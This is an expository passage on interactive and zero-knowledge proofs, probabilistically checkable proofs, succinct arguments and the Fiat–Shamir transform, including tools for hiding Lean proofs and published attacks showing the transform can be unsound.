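In 1988 *Everything Provable is Provable in Zero-Knowledge*, by Michael Ben-Or and six co-authors, extended this to claims that may have no short witness. It starts from interactive proofs in which the verifier tosses its coins openly. The prover follows the original protocol but sends commitments to its answers instead of the answers. At the end, the prover has to convince the verifier that the hidden answers would have passed. That claim is in NP, because the opened commitments would be a witness to it, so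 the prover can use the colouring protocol. The result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Nobody knew in 1988 how much "everything" covered. Shamir's theorem later showed that it covers all of PSPACE. In the chess example, a verifier can therefore become practically certain that White wins without seeing even the polynomials that sum up the games, since each polynomial stays in its envelope.

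### Having a solution

Sometimes the verifier already knows that a solution exists and needs proof that the prover has it. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, so the verifier learns nothing from a proof that a given 600-digit number has one. Proving possession of the factors would be much more informative, because everyone else may be unable to find them. Logging in to a computer system without sending the password is similar. A valid password certainly exists, and the system must check whether the person logging in has it.

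A proof of knowledge establishes possession. The difficulty is to say what it means for a program to have a solution, since it might store the solution in pieces or in some unrecognisable form. The definition that Mihir Bellare and Goldreich gave in 1992 uses an extractor, an algorithm that can run the prover's program, pause it, and return it to an earlier state. Suppose the prover convinces the verifier with probability p, and p is greater than a small number κ, the knowledge error. Then the extractor must obtain a witness in an expected time of at most

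q(n) / (p − κ),

where q is a polynomial and n is the length of the claim. A prover that is more convincing must give up its witness faster.

The colouring protocol has such an extractor. It runs the prover until the commitments have arrived and saves the prover's state. It then requests the two colours for the first edge, records them, restores the saved state, and repeats this for each remaining edge. If the prover can answer correctly for all 100 edges, the extractor gets a colour for every point that has an edge. Because the commitments are binding, a point has the same colour each time it appears, so the colouring is valid. A prover that passes a round with probability above 0.99 must sometimes be able to answer for all 100 edges, because if it failed on at least one edge for every set of commitments, it would pass with probability at most 0.99.

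A proof can be both zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier can't get the colouring, and a proof of knowledge, meaning that an algorithm called the extractor can. This is possible because the extractor can ask a hundred questions about the same set of commitments, while the verifier can ask only one. Nobody needs to run the extractor in practice, because its existence is enough to show that the prover's program contained a solution. It doesn't show how the prover came by the solution, so a program that had copied somebody else's colouring would also pass.

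### Secret proofs of theorems

A theorem is true if a correct proof of it exists, no matter who has the proof. Having the proof matters for priority, prizes and claims about what a mathematician or an AI system has achieved.

Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh turned the theory into zkPi, a working tool for the proof-checking language Lean. It takes a public theorem and a secret Lean proof and produces a short file showing that whoever made the file has a proof that the checker accepts. They presented zkPi in 2024, and the US National Security Agency gave it an annual research prize, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*. In tests with a limit of four and a half minutes per theorem, zkPi handled about 58 per cent of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14 per cent of those in mathlib, the main library of formalised mathematics. Luick,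 Kolesar and colleagues built a related system, described in *ZKSMT*, for the kind of logical formula that engineers use to show that a program is safe.

Laufer and his co-authors designed their checker by hand as an arithmetic circuit, and it leaves out some features of Lean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, tried two other routes. For microLean they wrote a small Lean-like language with a checker of about 100 lines, which they ported to a language designed for zero-knowledge proofs. For macroLean they took an existing checker for the whole of Lean and ran it inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs an ordinary program and produces evidence that it ran correctly. They timed both systems on three elementary theorems. The results for n + m = m + n were:

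| Method | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean alone, nothing hidden | – | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| microLean | 67 s | 576 ms | 3.5 MB |
| macroLean, without zero knowledge | 120 s | 135 ms | 5.6 MB |
| macroLean, with zero knowledge | 957 s | 276 ms | 4 KB |

At this scale the verifier gains only secrecy, since it could run Lean's own checker a hundred times in the time it takes to check macroLean's file. MacroLean's last step, which makes the file short and hides the proof, takes roughly a quarter of an hour however long the proof is. The step before it grows with the proof. MicroLean ran out of memory on the irrationality of √2, a theorem with a half-page proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines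 to check new results*.

MacroLean also seems to reveal slightly more than the simulator definition allows. Each file comes with the number of declarations in the Lean input and a SHA-256 hash of that input, a 256-bit fingerprint that changes completely if a single character does. Wang and his co-authors don't mention mixing in random data before computing the hash. Without it, anyone who guesses the proof can confirm the guess by hashing it, and a simulator that had only the theorem couldn't produce the right hash. The leak hardly matters for a long, original proof, which would be hard to guess, but it can expose an easily guessed one, such as a proof that n + m = m + n.

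There is demand for such proofs. In 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory while a committee of five physicists examines it. A zero-knowledge proof could let outsiders check the claim in the meantime, but only if OpenAI had a complete Lean version of the proof and a tool that could handle its size.

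### A written proof that hides its witness

The colouring protocol needs a prover present to answer questions, and it leaves a small chance of error. Tools like zkPi produce a single file, but a powerful enough prover could forge one. An ordinary written proof has none of these weaknesses. In 1994 Goldreich and Yair Oren showed that a zero-knowledge proof can avoid them all only if the problem is easy.

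If a zero-knowledge proof consists of one message, with no setup beforehand and no possibility of error, its claim can be settled efficiently without a prover. The proof's simulator can produce a message from the claim alone. If the claim is true, the verifier must accept the simulated message, since otherwise it could tell the message from a real one. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects, because no acceptable message exists. Running the simulator and then the verifier therefore settles the claim.

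Ilango (2025), in *Gödel in Cryptography*, gets around this by weakening the definition of zero-knowledge. His proofs have no simulator, but nobody can feasibly prove that. More precisely, let L be a system of axioms and rules, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and let λ be a number that sets the size of the protocol. A proof method is effectively zero-knowledge to L if every L-proof that no simulator exists at size λ is longer than any fixed power of λ.

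The construction needs two ingredients. One is a sequence of formulas ψ, easy to generate, that have no satisfying assignment although every L-proof of this fact is too long to write down. The other is a witness-indistinguishable proof, a single message that can never support a false claim. If a claim has several witnesses, the message doesn't reveal which of them the prover used. To prove that a formula φ is satisfiable, the prover sends a witness-indistinguishable proof of the statement

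"φ is satisfiable or ψ is satisfiable".

Since ψ isn't satisfiable, φ must be, so no false claim can be proved. If ψ had a satisfying assignment, anyone who held it could prove the same combined statement without a witness for φ, and nobody could tell the result from the prover's own message. This procedure would be a simulator. So any proof that no simulator exists would also prove that ψ is unsatisfiable, and L has no short proof of that.

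Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026) puts the combined statement in words: the map has a three-colouring, assuming that there is no efficient way to find a contradiction in the axioms of mathematics. In Ilango's paper, the formulas ψ express the consistency of a proof system other than L. In 1931, Gödel showed that a reasonable system of axioms can't prove its own consistency. Ilango uses a related, scaled-down theorem, in which the proof exists but is impractically long.

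A weakness that can't be proved can be as harmless as no weakness. Suppose an attacker had a program that read the proof and found the hidden witness, and suppose L had a short proof that no such program works if a simulator exists. A record of the program succeeding would then amount to a short proof that there is no simulator. The construction rules out such a proof, so the program can't succeed. The same reasoning covers every security property whose failure a test can detect, provided that L has a short proof that the property follows from the existence of a simulator. One consequence is the first single-message proof, with ordinary algorithms and no setup, that gives a reader no useful help in finding the witness. Amit Sahai, a cryptographer at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that he could hardly think of a real situation in which this would not be good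 enough.

The result depends on three unproved assumptions. Witness-indistinguishable proofs of the required kind must exist, coin tosses must add nothing essential to what a computer can do in polynomial time, and there must be no optimal proof system, meaning one whose proofs are never much longer than those of any rival. Ilango considers all three very plausible. "Longer than any fixed power" describes growth, so a user can't determine from it how large λ must be for a particular secret.

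Someone who reasons only within L can't confirm the guarantee of perfect soundness, because that would require a short proof that ψ is unsatisfiable. To be convinced that φ is satisfiable, a reader must also trust that a further system is consistent, which most mathematicians would readily accept. The whole proof is one message, so the reader can forward it to anyone, whereas the verifier in the colouring protocol can't usefully forward its record of the conversation.

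## Proofs checked by reading a few bits

Ilango's proof is a single message, but the reader still has to read all of it, as does the reader of an ordinary proof, because one false line can ruin the proof. If one line of a million-line proof is false, a reader who checks 1,000 lines at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and would have to check 990,000 lines to have a 99 per cent chance.

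Spot checks would work if every error, however small, affected a large part of the text. A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a proof that the prover has encoded to have this property. The sum-check protocol relies on a similar property, since two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. In a PCP, the prover writes the whole proof in advance, and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen bits.

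### Two budgets

A PCP verifier may toss at most r coins and read at most q bits of the proof. It uses the coin tosses to choose which positions to read, reads the bits there, and accepts or rejects. Arora and Barak, in *Computational Complexity*, require two things of it.

- Completeness: if the claim is true, there is a proof that the verifier accepts with probability 1.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts any text with probability at most 1/2.

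Repetition shrinks the soundness error as before, to 2^(−k) after k checks.

The graph protocol can be turned into a PCP in which the verifier reads just one bit. The prover writes a table in place of its answers, with one bit for every possible graph on the given points, recording whether that graph is a relabelling of G₀ or of G₁. The verifier shuffles one of the two graphs, as before, and looks up the result. For the ring and the two triangles, which each have six points, the table has 2^15 = 32,768 bits. For graphs with 100 points, it would have 2^4950 bits.

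The coin budget limits the useful length of a proof. With r coins and q bits per check, the verifier can reach at most q · 2^r positions, so 30 coins and 3 bits allow for about 3.2 billion. If r is proportional to the logarithm of the claim's length n, the proof has polynomial length. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, followed by Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, proved that this is enough for every problem in NP. Their result is the PCP theorem:

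NP = PCP(log n, 1).

The "1" means that the verifier reads a constant number of bits, regardless of n. One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. The verifier's coin tosses have only polynomially many possible outcomes, so anyone can run it on all of them, and a short PCP is therefore also an ordinary witness.

The claim "Theorem T has a proof of at most n symbols" is in NP, so the PCP theorem applies to mathematical proofs of any length. A prover that already has a proof can encode it in polynomial time, whereas the sum-check prover may need exponential time even if it knows why its claim is true.

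### The timetable as a table of sums

In a weaker version of the theorem, the verifier still reads a constant number of bits, but the proof can be exponentially long. Arora and Barak prove this version for systems of quadratic equations whose variables are 0 or 1, with addition modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0.

The exam timetable can be written as such a system, using the same 12,000 variables, one for each pair of an exam and a slot. For each exam, the 30 variables must add up to 1, and the product of any two of them must be 0. If two exams share a student, the product of their variables for the same slot must also be 0. A single variable counts as a quadratic term because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

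Let u be the list of the n variables' values. The honest prover writes two tables.

- The table f has an entry for every list r of n bits. The entry is f(r) = u₁r₁ + … + uₙrₙ, the sum of the values that r selects.
- The table g does the same for the n² products uᵢuⱼ. It has an entry for every list of n² bits, namely the sum of the products that the list selects.

If n is 3 and u is (1, 0, 1), f looks like this:

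| r | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(r) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the middle value of u to 1 changes the entries at 010, 011, 110 and 111, which is half the table. The tables for any two different lists u also differ in half their entries, because exactly half of all lists r select an odd number of the places where the two lists differ. A mistake in one bit of the witness therefore makes half the text wrong.

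A dishonest prover may not write sums at all, so the verifier tests for that first. Tables of this kind are exactly the linear ones, which satisfy

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for all x and y, where x + y means adding the two lists place by place. The verifier picks x and y at random, reads the three entries and checks the equation. If the prover has changed the entry at 011 to 0, the choice x = 001 and y = 010 exposes it, because 1 + 0 is not 0. Of the 64 possible choices, 18 do so.

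Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proved that a table that passes this test with probability ρ above 1/2 agrees with some linear table on at least a fraction ρ of its entries. A table that differs from the nearest linear table in 10 per cent of its entries therefore passes one test with probability at most 0.9, and 44 tests with probability at most 0.9^44, or about 1 per cent. The 44 tests read 132 bits in total, whether the table has a thousand entries or 2^12,000.

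The test will usually miss a few wrong entries, so the verifier never relies on the entry it wants. To find the value at x, it picks a random x′, reads f(x′) and f(x + x′), and adds them. Each of these two positions is random on its own, so if one entry in 1,000 is wrong, the sum is right with probability at least 99.8 per cent, even if the prover has falsified the entry at x. If 10 per cent of entries were wrong, the guarantee would be only 80 per cent, so Arora and Barak's verifier requires 99.9 per cent agreement with a linear table. Testing for that level of agreement with the same 1 per cent risk takes about 4,600 tests, or 14,000 bits, for each table.

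The verifier has now established that f encodes some list u and that g encodes some list w of n² bits, but w may be unrelated to u. For the consistency check, it picks two random lists r and r′ and compares f(r) · f(r′) with the entry of g that selects uᵢuⱼ whenever rᵢ and r′ⱼ are both 1. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the two are equal if w is the list of products uᵢuⱼ. For u = (1, 0, 1), r = 110 and r′ = 011, both entries of f are 1, and g should contain u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₂ + u₂u₃ = 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. If w is not the list of products, at least a quarter of all pairs r, r′ give a mismatch, so ten rounds all miss the error with probability below 6 per cent. The check uses only a tiny part of g, which a dishonest prover could fill in specially, so the verifier reads those entries through random positions to prevent this.

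The verifier still has to check the equations. Each one requires certain products to add up to 0 or 1, so one value from g is enough to check it. But the timetable has more than 174,000 equations, even before counting those for clashes between exams, and the number of bits read must not grow with the number of equations. The verifier therefore tosses a coin for each equation, adds together the equations whose coins come up heads, and checks only the total. If u violates any equation, then with probability 1/2 the total includes an odd number of violated equations, and u violates the total as well.

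A false claim passes all these checks with probability at most 0.8, by Arora and Barak's estimate, so repeating them 21 times brings that probability below 1 per cent. The drawback is the proof's length. For the timetable, f has 2^12,000 bits and g has 2^144,000,000, so the verifier must toss 288 million coins to choose one pair of positions in g.

### Getting down to polynomial length

Low-degree polynomials spread errors almost as well as tables of all possible sums, and take up far less space. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) uses them to encode a three-colouring of a graph. The honest prover places the colours at the points of a small grid and extends them to a low-degree polynomial over a large field. From this polynomial it builds others that are 0 on the whole grid if the colouring is valid.

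The prover has to show that such a polynomial P is 0 at every grid point without making the verifier visit them all. Let Zᵢ be the simplest polynomial that is 0 whenever the i-th coordinate has one of the values used in the grid. Then P is 0 on the grid exactly when it can be written as

P = Q₁Z₁ + … + QₘZₘ

for some polynomials Qᵢ of lower degree than P. The prover includes the Qᵢ in encoded form, and the verifier checks the equation at a random point. This takes the place of the rounds of sum-check that earlier constructions needed.

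The verifier must also test that the tables contain low-degree polynomials. To make this possible, the prover adds a second table that gives, for every line through the space, the one-variable polynomial that the big polynomial becomes on that line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, and checks that the two tables agree there. This takes only two look-ups, but each entry in the table of lines is an entire polynomial, whose length in bits grows with the graph.

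Earlier algebraic proofs solved this problem by composition: a second PCP shows that the first verifier would have accepted, so nobody has to read the first PCP's long entries in full. Amireddy and colleagues instead re-encode the entries by splitting exponents into digits. In base 10, for example, X^47 becomes the product of a variable for "4 in the tens place" and a variable for "7 in the units place". Any polynomial of degree up to 99 then becomes a polynomial of degree 2 in 20 variables. A constant number of look-ups can test for such a low degree, and a further encoding turns the values into bits. Pseudocode for the verifier and the honest prover takes about a page each. Amireddy and colleagues have implemented both in Python, and another researcher, Lee, has formalised the proof in Lean.

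Irit Dinur's proof, published in 2007, uses much less algebra. It starts from a graph that has no three-colouring. The best attempt at colouring it may give the same colour to both ends of only one edge in a million, so checking one random edge would almost certainly miss the error, just as reading one random line of an ordinary proof could. Gap amplification, carried out in rounds of four steps, raises the share of checks that must fail.

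1. Add edges that impose no condition, so that random walks through the graph spread out quickly.
2. Have the prover write down, for each point, the colours of all points within a few steps of it. The same colour now appears in many entries.
3. Replace the old checks with new ones, each of which follows a short random walk and compares the entries at its two ends with each other and with the rules for the edges between them. A bad edge lies on many walks, so it spoils many checks.
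4. Use a small PCP for each new check to bring the entries back to their original size. Each check involves only a bounded number of bits, so even the exponentially long construction is affordable here.

Each round at least doubles the share of failing checks, until the share reaches a fixed constant. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. Each round also lengthens the text by a constant factor, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size, so the final text has polynomial length.

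The constant number of bits can be small. *Small PCPs with low query complexity* gives a verifier that reads at most 16 bits of a proof whose length is roughly the cube of the claim's length, with a soundness error close to 1/2. In 1997 Johan Håstad gave a verifier that reads only three. His prover encodes each entry of an earlier PCP as a table listing the value of every yes-or-no function of that entry. The verifier then runs a version of the linearity test on two related tables. It reads one bit from one table and two from the other, shifting one of the positions slightly at random, and checks whether the sum of the three bits has the expected value. For any small ε chosen in advance, it accepts a correct proof with probability at least 1 − ε and a false claim with probability at most 1/2 + ε. If the verifier runs the test twenty times, it reads 60 bits, and a false claim has about a one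 in a million chance of passing every time.

Håstad's verifier has to reject correct proofs occasionally. If it never did, its possible checks together would form a system of linear equations that has a solution exactly when the claim is true. Computers can solve such systems quickly, so P would equal NP. The three-bit result also limits how well fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to some problems.

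### A text that nobody reads for its ideas

A typical entry of f in the timetable proof records whether the number of exam-slot pairs in use, among a set of about 6,000, is odd or even. The verifier reads just enough of these entries to be convinced that a timetable exists. The entries have no other use, and even a thousand of them would not help a student find out when the chemistry exam is.

An encoded proof is harder to understand than the original, but it doesn't hide the original. The entries of f for lists with a single 1 are the values of the variables, so 12,000 look-ups recover the entire timetable. Arora and Barak observe that the encodings behind the PCP theorem can in general be decoded efficiently. For a theorem, decoding returns the formal proof that the prover started with, which a human reader may or may not be able to follow.

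A PCP does not automatically hide the witness. A zero-knowledge PCP reveals nothing except the truth of the claim to anyone who reads at most b bits of it, though the honest verifier needs to read only a constant number. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026) gives such a proof for a computation of T steps, with length (T + b) times a fixed power of log(T + b).

### One reliable PC

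A year before the PCP theorem, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues described a practical use for such encodings in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991). They wrote that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if these run unreliable software on untested hardware. Each supercomputer returns its result with an encoded record of the computation, and the PC spot-checks the record. Only the checker has to be trustworthy, and because it is the same small program for every task, engineers could verify it once and build it into a chip. Repeating the computation would be slower and might repeat a systematic error.

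Their bounds also show that this was far from practical. For a computation of t steps, the record takes about t^(1+ε) steps to produce, and the checker needs (log t)^(O(1/ε)) steps, where ε is a positive number of the user's choice. For a trillion-step computation with ε = 0.1, producing the record takes about 16 times as many steps as the computation, which may be acceptable. But log t is about 40, so even if the constant hidden in the exponent were only 1, the checker would need 40^10 steps, about ten thousand times as many as the computation. Later constructions are far more efficient. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, a survey that opens with the sentence about the PC, describes the progress as "from theoretical possibility to near practicality".

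The checker also needs the claim itself in encoded form. Otherwise the prover could supply a valid proof of a claim that differs from the intended one by a single digit, and a checker that reads only a few bits of the claim would probably miss the difference.

Storing the whole record may take too much space, so Babai and colleagues let the supercomputer provide a program that computes any requested bit. Unlike a written text, such a program can mislead the checker by adapting each answer to earlier questions. To detect this, they run a separate copy of the program. After questioning the original, the checker picks one of its questions at random and puts it to the copy, which hasn't received the others. If the two would disagree on one question in 20, a hundred repetitions have a 0.6 per cent chance of missing this.

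### Provers that cannot talk to each other

The copy acts as a second prover, which greatly extends what a verifier can check. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that MIP = NEXP. MIP contains the problems whose "yes" answers several provers can prove to a polynomial-time verifier if the provers can't communicate during the questioning. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that may be exponentially long and take up to exponential time to check. Separating the provers helps because none of them knows what the others have been asked, so their answers will reliably agree only if they all follow a text agreed beforehand. With a single prover, the verifier can check only problems in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is smaller than NEXP.

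In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that MIP* = RE. The star means the provers may share entangled quantum particles, which let them give correlated answers but not send messages. RE contains every problem whose "yes" answers a computer can confirm, however long it takes, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Keeping the provers apart helps because they can produce some correlations only by making particular measurements. The verifier can use this to force them to generate questions far too long for it to ask, and to answer them honestly.

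### Holding one prover to its text

Keeping provers apart is awkward in practice. Kilian's *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (1992) used cryptography to make a single prover stick to one text without sending it. His protocol needs a collision-resistant hash function, which turns any input into a short value, say 256 bits, so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value.

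1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover writes out the PCP and hashes it in a tree. It hashes neighbouring pieces of the text in pairs, then hashes the resulting values in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. It sends only the root.
3. The verifier tosses the PCP verifier's coins and sends them.
4. The prover sends the bits at the chosen positions. With each bit it sends the neighbouring hash values on the way up to the root.

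The verifier recomputes each path, compares the result with the root, and then applies the PCP's check to the bits. A prover could give different values for the same bit, depending on the questions, only if it found two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path. If it can't, the root commits it to a single text, and the soundness of the PCP applies.

Suppose the PCP has 2^40 bits, or about 137 gigabytes, and the verifier reads 60 of them. Each path has 40 levels with one 32-byte hash value per level, so the prover sends about 77 kilobytes in total. The prover still has to compute the whole PCP, but the verifier never receives it.

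Kilian's protocol is an argument, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions and answer as it liked. Theorists doubt that any protocol can save this much communication for every problem in NP without assuming a limit on the prover's computing power, since such a protocol would have consequences for complexity classes that few of them believe. After the root arrives, the verifier sends only random coin flips, which makes it possible to remove the interaction altogether.

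## Passing the conviction on: transcripts and the Fiat–Shamir transform

In Kilian's protocol the verifier sends only a hash function and some random coin flips, but the order of the messages is essential. A prover that saw the coin flips before fixing the root could write a text that is correct at exactly the positions the verifier will read. A transcript lists the messages each party sent, but it doesn't prove that the root came first. The verifier knows the order because it took part, while a colleague who gets the transcript later has to trust the verifier.

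### A conversation written backwards

A protocol Claus Schnorr presented in 1989 is simple enough to show the whole problem. The prover wants to show that it knows a secret number x, for instance to log in to a computer. Everyone knows a prime p, a base g and a value y, which is the remainder when g^x is divided by p. Computing y from x is easy, but for suitable primes with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a feasible way to compute x from y.

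Let p = 23, g = 2 and x = 7. Then 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, so y = 13. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so both parties calculate exponents modulo 11.

1. The prover picks a random exponent k and sends the commitment t = g^k. With k = 4, t is 16.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. The prover sends the response s = k + c · x. Here 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.
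4. The verifier accepts if g^s = t · y^c modulo p. Here both sides equal 8.

A prover that can answer two different challenges to the same commitment must have the secret. If the challenge had been 5, the honest prover would have replied 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. The two responses differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so 2x = 3 modulo 11, which gives x = 7. A prover without the secret can therefore prepare for only one of the 11 challenges, and it must send its commitment before it learns the challenge.

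Someone who doesn't know the secret can still write a convincing record by working backwards. The forger picks the challenge 5 and the response 9, then finds a commitment t that fits. The check requires 2^9 = t · 13^5 modulo 23, which reduces to 6 = 4t, so t = 13.

| Record | Commitment t | Challenge c | Response s | 2^s | t · 13^c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 16 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Forged | 13 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

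121 records pass the check, one for each pair of challenge and response. Real conversations with an honest verifier produce all 121 equally often, and so does a forger who picks the pair at random, as a zero-knowledge simulator would. Nobody can therefore tell from a record whether it came from a real conversation or a forger.

The verifier was convinced because it chose the challenge itself, unpredictably, after receiving the prover's commitment. Even a transcript of a real conversation may be worthless as evidence to anyone else, because the verifier and prover could have agreed on the challenge beforehand.

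### Deniable proofs

Some people want their proofs to convince only the recipient. In off-the-record messaging, the recipient can be sure who sent a message, but no record can later convince an outsider of what the sender wrote. This property, called deniability, would suit a source who wants a journalist to believe a message but doesn't want it used as evidence against her. *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures*, by Damgård, Haagh and colleagues, extends off-the-record messaging to groups.

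A live conversation isn't always deniable. In 1989 David Chaum and Hans van Antwerpen proposed signatures that nobody could check without the signer's cooperation, so that the signer could control who became convinced. According to Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch (2003), the scheme is weak because signers don't know to whom they are proving anything. The apparent verifier may be passing on questions from a hidden accomplice, who knows the questions were fresh, so the answers convince both of them.

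Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, in *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications*, addressed this in 1996 by naming the person whom a proof should convince. One way to build such a proof is to have the prover show that

"the claim is true, or I know the verifier's secret key".

The named verifier knows that nobody else has its key, so it concludes that the claim is true. An outsider can't conclude anything, because the verifier could have used its key to produce the same proof for a false claim. Ilango's proofs also join two statements with "or", but their second statement is false, so nobody can prove it on its own.

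Deniability is a defect in science, in court and in public oversight. A referee who has questioned a prover can only tell a journal's readers that she is satisfied. A court that accepts an inspector's transcript relies on the inspector's honesty, and the inspector's successor can't recheck the work without the prover's help.

One remedy is to draw the questions in public. The prover could print its commitment in a newspaper and take the next lottery draw as the challenge. Anyone who trusts the lottery and has an old copy of the newspaper could then check the record. But every round needs its own draw, so the layer-by-layer check of a trillion-gate circuit, which took about 12,000 rounds, would last about 230 years with a weekly lottery.

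### Computing the questions with a hash function

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a much faster substitute for the lottery. In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover computes the verifier's questions itself, using a public hash function.

1. The prover prepares its first message as usual.
2. It hashes the statement together with this message and uses the result as the verifier's question.
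3. It works out its answer. If there are more rounds, it hashes the statement and all the messages so far to get the next question, and continues in the same way.
4. It publishes the statement and its messages. A reader recomputes every hash and then makes the verifier's checks.

The method needs a verifier whose questions are simply random bits, as in the sum-check protocol. It doesn't work directly for the graph protocol of the first section, whose verifier has to hide its coin flips from the prover.

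For Schnorr's protocol with the small numbers above, a toy hash rule could add the public value to the commitment and take the remainder modulo 11. The honest prover commits to 16 and gets the challenge 13 + 16 = 29, which is 7 modulo 11. Its response is 4 + 7 × 7 = 53, which is 9 modulo 11. A reader who receives the numbers 16 and 9 recomputes the challenge and finds that 2^9 and 16 · 13^7 are both 6 modulo 23. The forged record now fails because its commitment of 13 gives the challenge 13 + 13 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11, and the forger used 5.

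With only 11 possible challenges, a forger who keeps trying will soon find a record that fits. Real hash functions have so many possible outputs, often 2^256, that this is hopeless. The statement must be part of what the prover hashes, because otherwise a prover could choose its messages first and then look for a false statement that matches them. If the prover also includes a document in the hash, the proof becomes a digital signature on that document.

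### The random-oracle argument

The usual argument for the transform treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary box that anyone can query. It returns fresh random bits for each new input and the same bits whenever that input is repeated. A prover can't learn the challenge for a commitment without first submitting the commitment to the box. Anyone who reads the transcript later can therefore use the hash to confirm that the commitment came before the challenge, which the transcript alone could not show.

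A dishonest prover can still discard an unfavourable challenge and start again with a new commitment. If a false claim passes one challenge with probability s, a prover who makes Q attempts succeeds with probability at most about Q · s. The underlying interactive proof therefore needs a far smaller soundness error than it would if it were run live. An error of 2^(−20), about one in a million, is acceptable when each failure exposes the prover, but not when a computer can make a million attempts in private. With an error of 2^(−128), a prover who makes 2^80 attempts succeeds with probability at most about one in 280 trillion.

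The number of rounds matters too. A false colouring with one bad edge out of 100 survives each round of the colouring protocol with probability 0.99. If the prover hashes after every round, it can retry any round that goes wrong and get through 2,000 rounds in about 2,020 attempts. If it has to commit to all 2,000 rounds before one hash determines all the edges, it needs about half a billion attempts. That is still too few for safety, and reducing the error to 2^(−128) takes about 8,800 rounds. The sum-check protocol doesn't have this weakness when the field is large enough, because each round then has a tiny error.

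In 1994 Silvio Micali applied the transform to Kilian's protocol. The prover hashes the root of its tree to find out which bits of the PCP it must reveal, then publishes the root, the bits and their paths. In the earlier example, with a PCP of 2^40 bits, 60 bits were enough for a live verifier. Micali's prover would reveal 384, because Håstad's three-bit check has to run about 128 times to reach an error near 2^(−128). Those bits and their paths take up about half a megabyte. Anyone can store that file, forward it and check it, however long the original proof was.

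The transform turns interactive proofs into arguments, because a prover with unlimited computing power could search until it found a lucky commitment. It also removes the prover's deniability. In 2003, Pass pointed out in *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model* that the definition of zero knowledge loses part of its meaning when there is a random oracle. In proofs that rely on one, the simulator may choose the oracle's answers, so it can write a conversation backwards and then set the hash to match. A real verifier can't do that with a hash function that everyone else can compute. It still learns nothing about the witness, but it now holds a file that convinces other people and that it could not have made itself. Pass found that a two-message protocol can restore deniability in the random oracle model, but a single message can't, since anyone who receives a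 forwarded copy can check it just as well as the intended reader.

### When the hash function is part of the claim

A random oracle has no description shorter than the full list of its answers, whereas a hash function is a short public program. In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai used this difference to build a protocol that is sound when run interactively but unsound after the transform, whichever hash function the parties choose.

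Their work drew on Boaz Barak's idea of giving the prover a second way to pass. The verifier accepts if the prover either proves its claim or has committed in advance to a program that predicts the verifier's next question. In a live conversation the second option is harmless, because no program fixed beforehand can predict fresh coin flips. After the transform, the hash function generates the questions, so the prover can commit to that function and get any claim accepted, even a false one.

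*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard protocol already in practical use. The attack considerably weakens the defence that the transform fails only for protocols designed to fail. Defenders could argue this about the earlier example because nobody would put such an option into a practical protocol. The protocol attacked in 2025 combines the layer-by-layer method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum with a commitment to a hidden input. It lets a prover show that a circuit gives a certain output on some input that the prover keeps to itself.

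Here the circuit itself can predict the random point used in the layer-by-layer check, so no one has to add a second way to pass. A false claim passes the check if two polynomials happen to agree at that point, which a hash determines after the transform. A circuit that contains the hash function can compute the point while it runs and adjust its own values so that the false claim matches the truth there.

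Khovratovich and colleagues show that this works for every choice of hash function and can affect any computation. Given any circuit and any desired output, an attacker can build a second circuit that computes the same function, along with an accepted proof that the second circuit produced that output. Checking that a circuit computes the right function therefore doesn't protect a reviewer, because safety depends on how the designer built it. In these attacks the designer must know the hash function. Other versions use a circuit that doesn't depend on the hash function, but they need either a very deep circuit or further cryptographic assumptions.

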